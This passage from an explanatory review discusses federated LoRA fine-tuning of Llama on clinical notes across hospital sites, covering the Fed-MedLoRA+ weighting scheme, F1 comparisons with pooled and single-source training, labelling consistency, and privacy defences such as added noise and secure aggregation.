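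*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* compared local, federated and pooled training at three real health systems, using coded records instead of notes. Federated training performed nearly as well as pooled training, and most of the gain came in the first five to ten rounds. But pooling added little to full local training, so there was little benefit for federated training to recover. The multi-site models were most useful to institutions with little data of their own.

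### Federated fine-tuning of large language models

Sending a whole LLM back and forth would take far more time and equipment than sending BERT. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, avoid this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If *W* is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted version is

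*W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *W* has about 16.8 million numbers. With the team's setting of 16 for the narrow dimension, *B* and *A* together have only 131,072.

The hospitals send only *B* and *A*. For an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model from Meta, this reduced the total traffic between two sites and the server during training from 239 gigabytes to 1.25 gigabytes. The training also fits on a single consumer graphics card.

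The server averages *B* and *A* separately, which isn't the same as averaging their products. In an extreme case, *B* and *A* are single numbers, both equal to 1 at one hospital and −1 at the other. Their product is 1 at both hospitals, but the averages of *B* and *A* are both 0, so the combined change is 0 instead of 1. In practice, the hospitals' copies start from the same point and shouldn't diverge this far, but the effect could explain some of the gap between federated and pooled training.

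The team's second version, Fed-MedLoRA+, also gives more weight to sites whose updates work well on a small validation set (five records in these experiments). It weights each site by its number of examples times *e* raised to minus its validation error. Two sites of equal size with errors of 0.5 and 0.7 would get weights of about 55% and 45%, so the adjustment is mild unless one site does much worse. If the five records resemble one hospital's notes, that hospital gets extra influence.

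The sites were existing corpora rather than hospitals connected by a network. The two-site model learned from 25 MIMIC-III documents and 96 from MTSamples, a public collection of transcribed medical reports. One task was to mark problems, treatments, tests and drugs. The other was to link them to details such as a dose or a negation. These are exact-match F1 scores for Llama:

| Task and test notes | Trained on one source (average) | Federated (Fed-MedLoRA+) | Pooled |
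|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, MIMIC-III | 0.803 | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| Phrases, UT Physicians | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| Linked details, MIMIC-III | 0.648 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Linked details, UT Physicians | 0.730 | 0.793 | 0.803 |

Federated training came within about 0.01 of pooled training in every row. Its advantage over single-source training is harder to interpret, because the first column averages the scores of the model trained on MIMIC-III and the one trained on MTSamples. If the MIMIC model scored 0.850 on MIMIC's phrases and the MTSamples model scored 0.756, the average would match the published 0.803, but MIMIC's hospital would have gained nothing from joining.

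UT Physicians, a Texas medical group, supplied no training notes for these models, so its results are a fairer test. On its notes, federated training scored higher than the average of the two single-source models, by 0.034 for phrases and 0.063 for linked details. But federated training also used about twice as much data, and one of the single-source models may have done better than their average.

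When the team added UT Physicians as a third training source, F1 for phrases on MIMIC-III fell from 0.850 to 0.803 with federated training and from 0.856 to 0.840 with pooled training. The three-site scores have wide margins of error, but if the larger drop with federated training is real, it suggests that averaging worked less well with more varied sources, apart from any problem with the added data itself.

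Li and colleagues then tested the models on 291 newly labelled sentences from Yale New Haven Health. Llama had an F1 of 0.397 without fine-tuning, 0.720 after federated training on two sources, and 0.730 after federated training on three. The federated scores were almost the same as those from pooled training. This is encouraging for a hospital with no labels of its own, but the sentences came from only four patients' records. The test also included no Llama model fine-tuned on a single source, so the gain may be due to fine-tuning in general rather than to using several sites.

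The team also simulated up to ten sites, using a smaller Llama model. With ten sites, federated training scored 3.9 points lower than pooled training for phrases and 7.5 points lower for linked details. The simulated sites were random parts of the combined corpora, so ten real hospitals might be harder to combine.

### Labels and label rates

Laparra, Bethard and Miller objected in 2020 that federated learning assumes somebody can label notes at every site. Li and colleagues partly answered this with an experiment that removed the labels for linked details from MTSamples and kept only its phrase labels. Fed-MedLoRA+ scored 0.768 on linked details in the MTSamples test notes, compared with 0.826 when both sources had full labels. A hospital can evidently benefit from another's labels for a task it hasn't labelled itself, but the experiment didn't include a hospital with no labels at all.

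When hospitals label their own notes, their annotation guidelines have to agree. Federated training makes disagreements harder to find because nobody can read all the examples. Of the 200 errors that Li and colleagues reviewed, 90 involved a phrase that began or ended in the wrong place, which conflicting guidelines can cause. Hospitals could use public notes to check for conflicts before training.

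Label rates can still differ between hospitals when each keeps its own notes, so confounding by provenance remains possible, though none of these studies tested for it. The hospitals can at least compare how often each label occurs, since totals reveal much less than notes. If the rates differ widely, each hospital could resample its own training data to an agreed rate without sharing any text.

### What model updates can reveal

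Federated learning might still expose patients, so Peng and colleagues go too far when they write that it "strictly ensures data privacy". Li and colleagues list several ways this could happen. Somebody with access to a model update might reconstruct part of the text behind it, or work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. A finished model may also have memorised sensitive passages. Sharing one trained model carries some of the same risks.

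One defence is to add random noise. In Li and colleagues' version, each hospital shrinks any update above a size limit, then adds noise to every number in the update before sending it. A small amount of noise hardly changed F1, while the largest amount they tried lowered it by about 5%. They didn't try to extract patient information from the noisy updates, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection the noise gives. They also don't claim a formal guarantee of differential privacy, which would mathematically limit how much any one record could affect what the hospital sends.

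Another defence is secure aggregation, which lets a server combine updates without seeing any single hospital's contribution. This works with ordinary averaging but conflicts with Fed-MedLoRA+, whose server has to test each hospital's update separately to decide how much weight to give it. Protecting the average from one hospital's bad data may therefore require hospitals to reveal more to the server.

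Hospitals can also de-identify their notes before training, as was done with the Mayo data used to train the SemEval model. Text recovered from the model would then contain few names or dates, only those that de-identification missed. But de-identification delayed the COVID-19 study, and requiring it removes some of the convenience of leaving the notes where they are.
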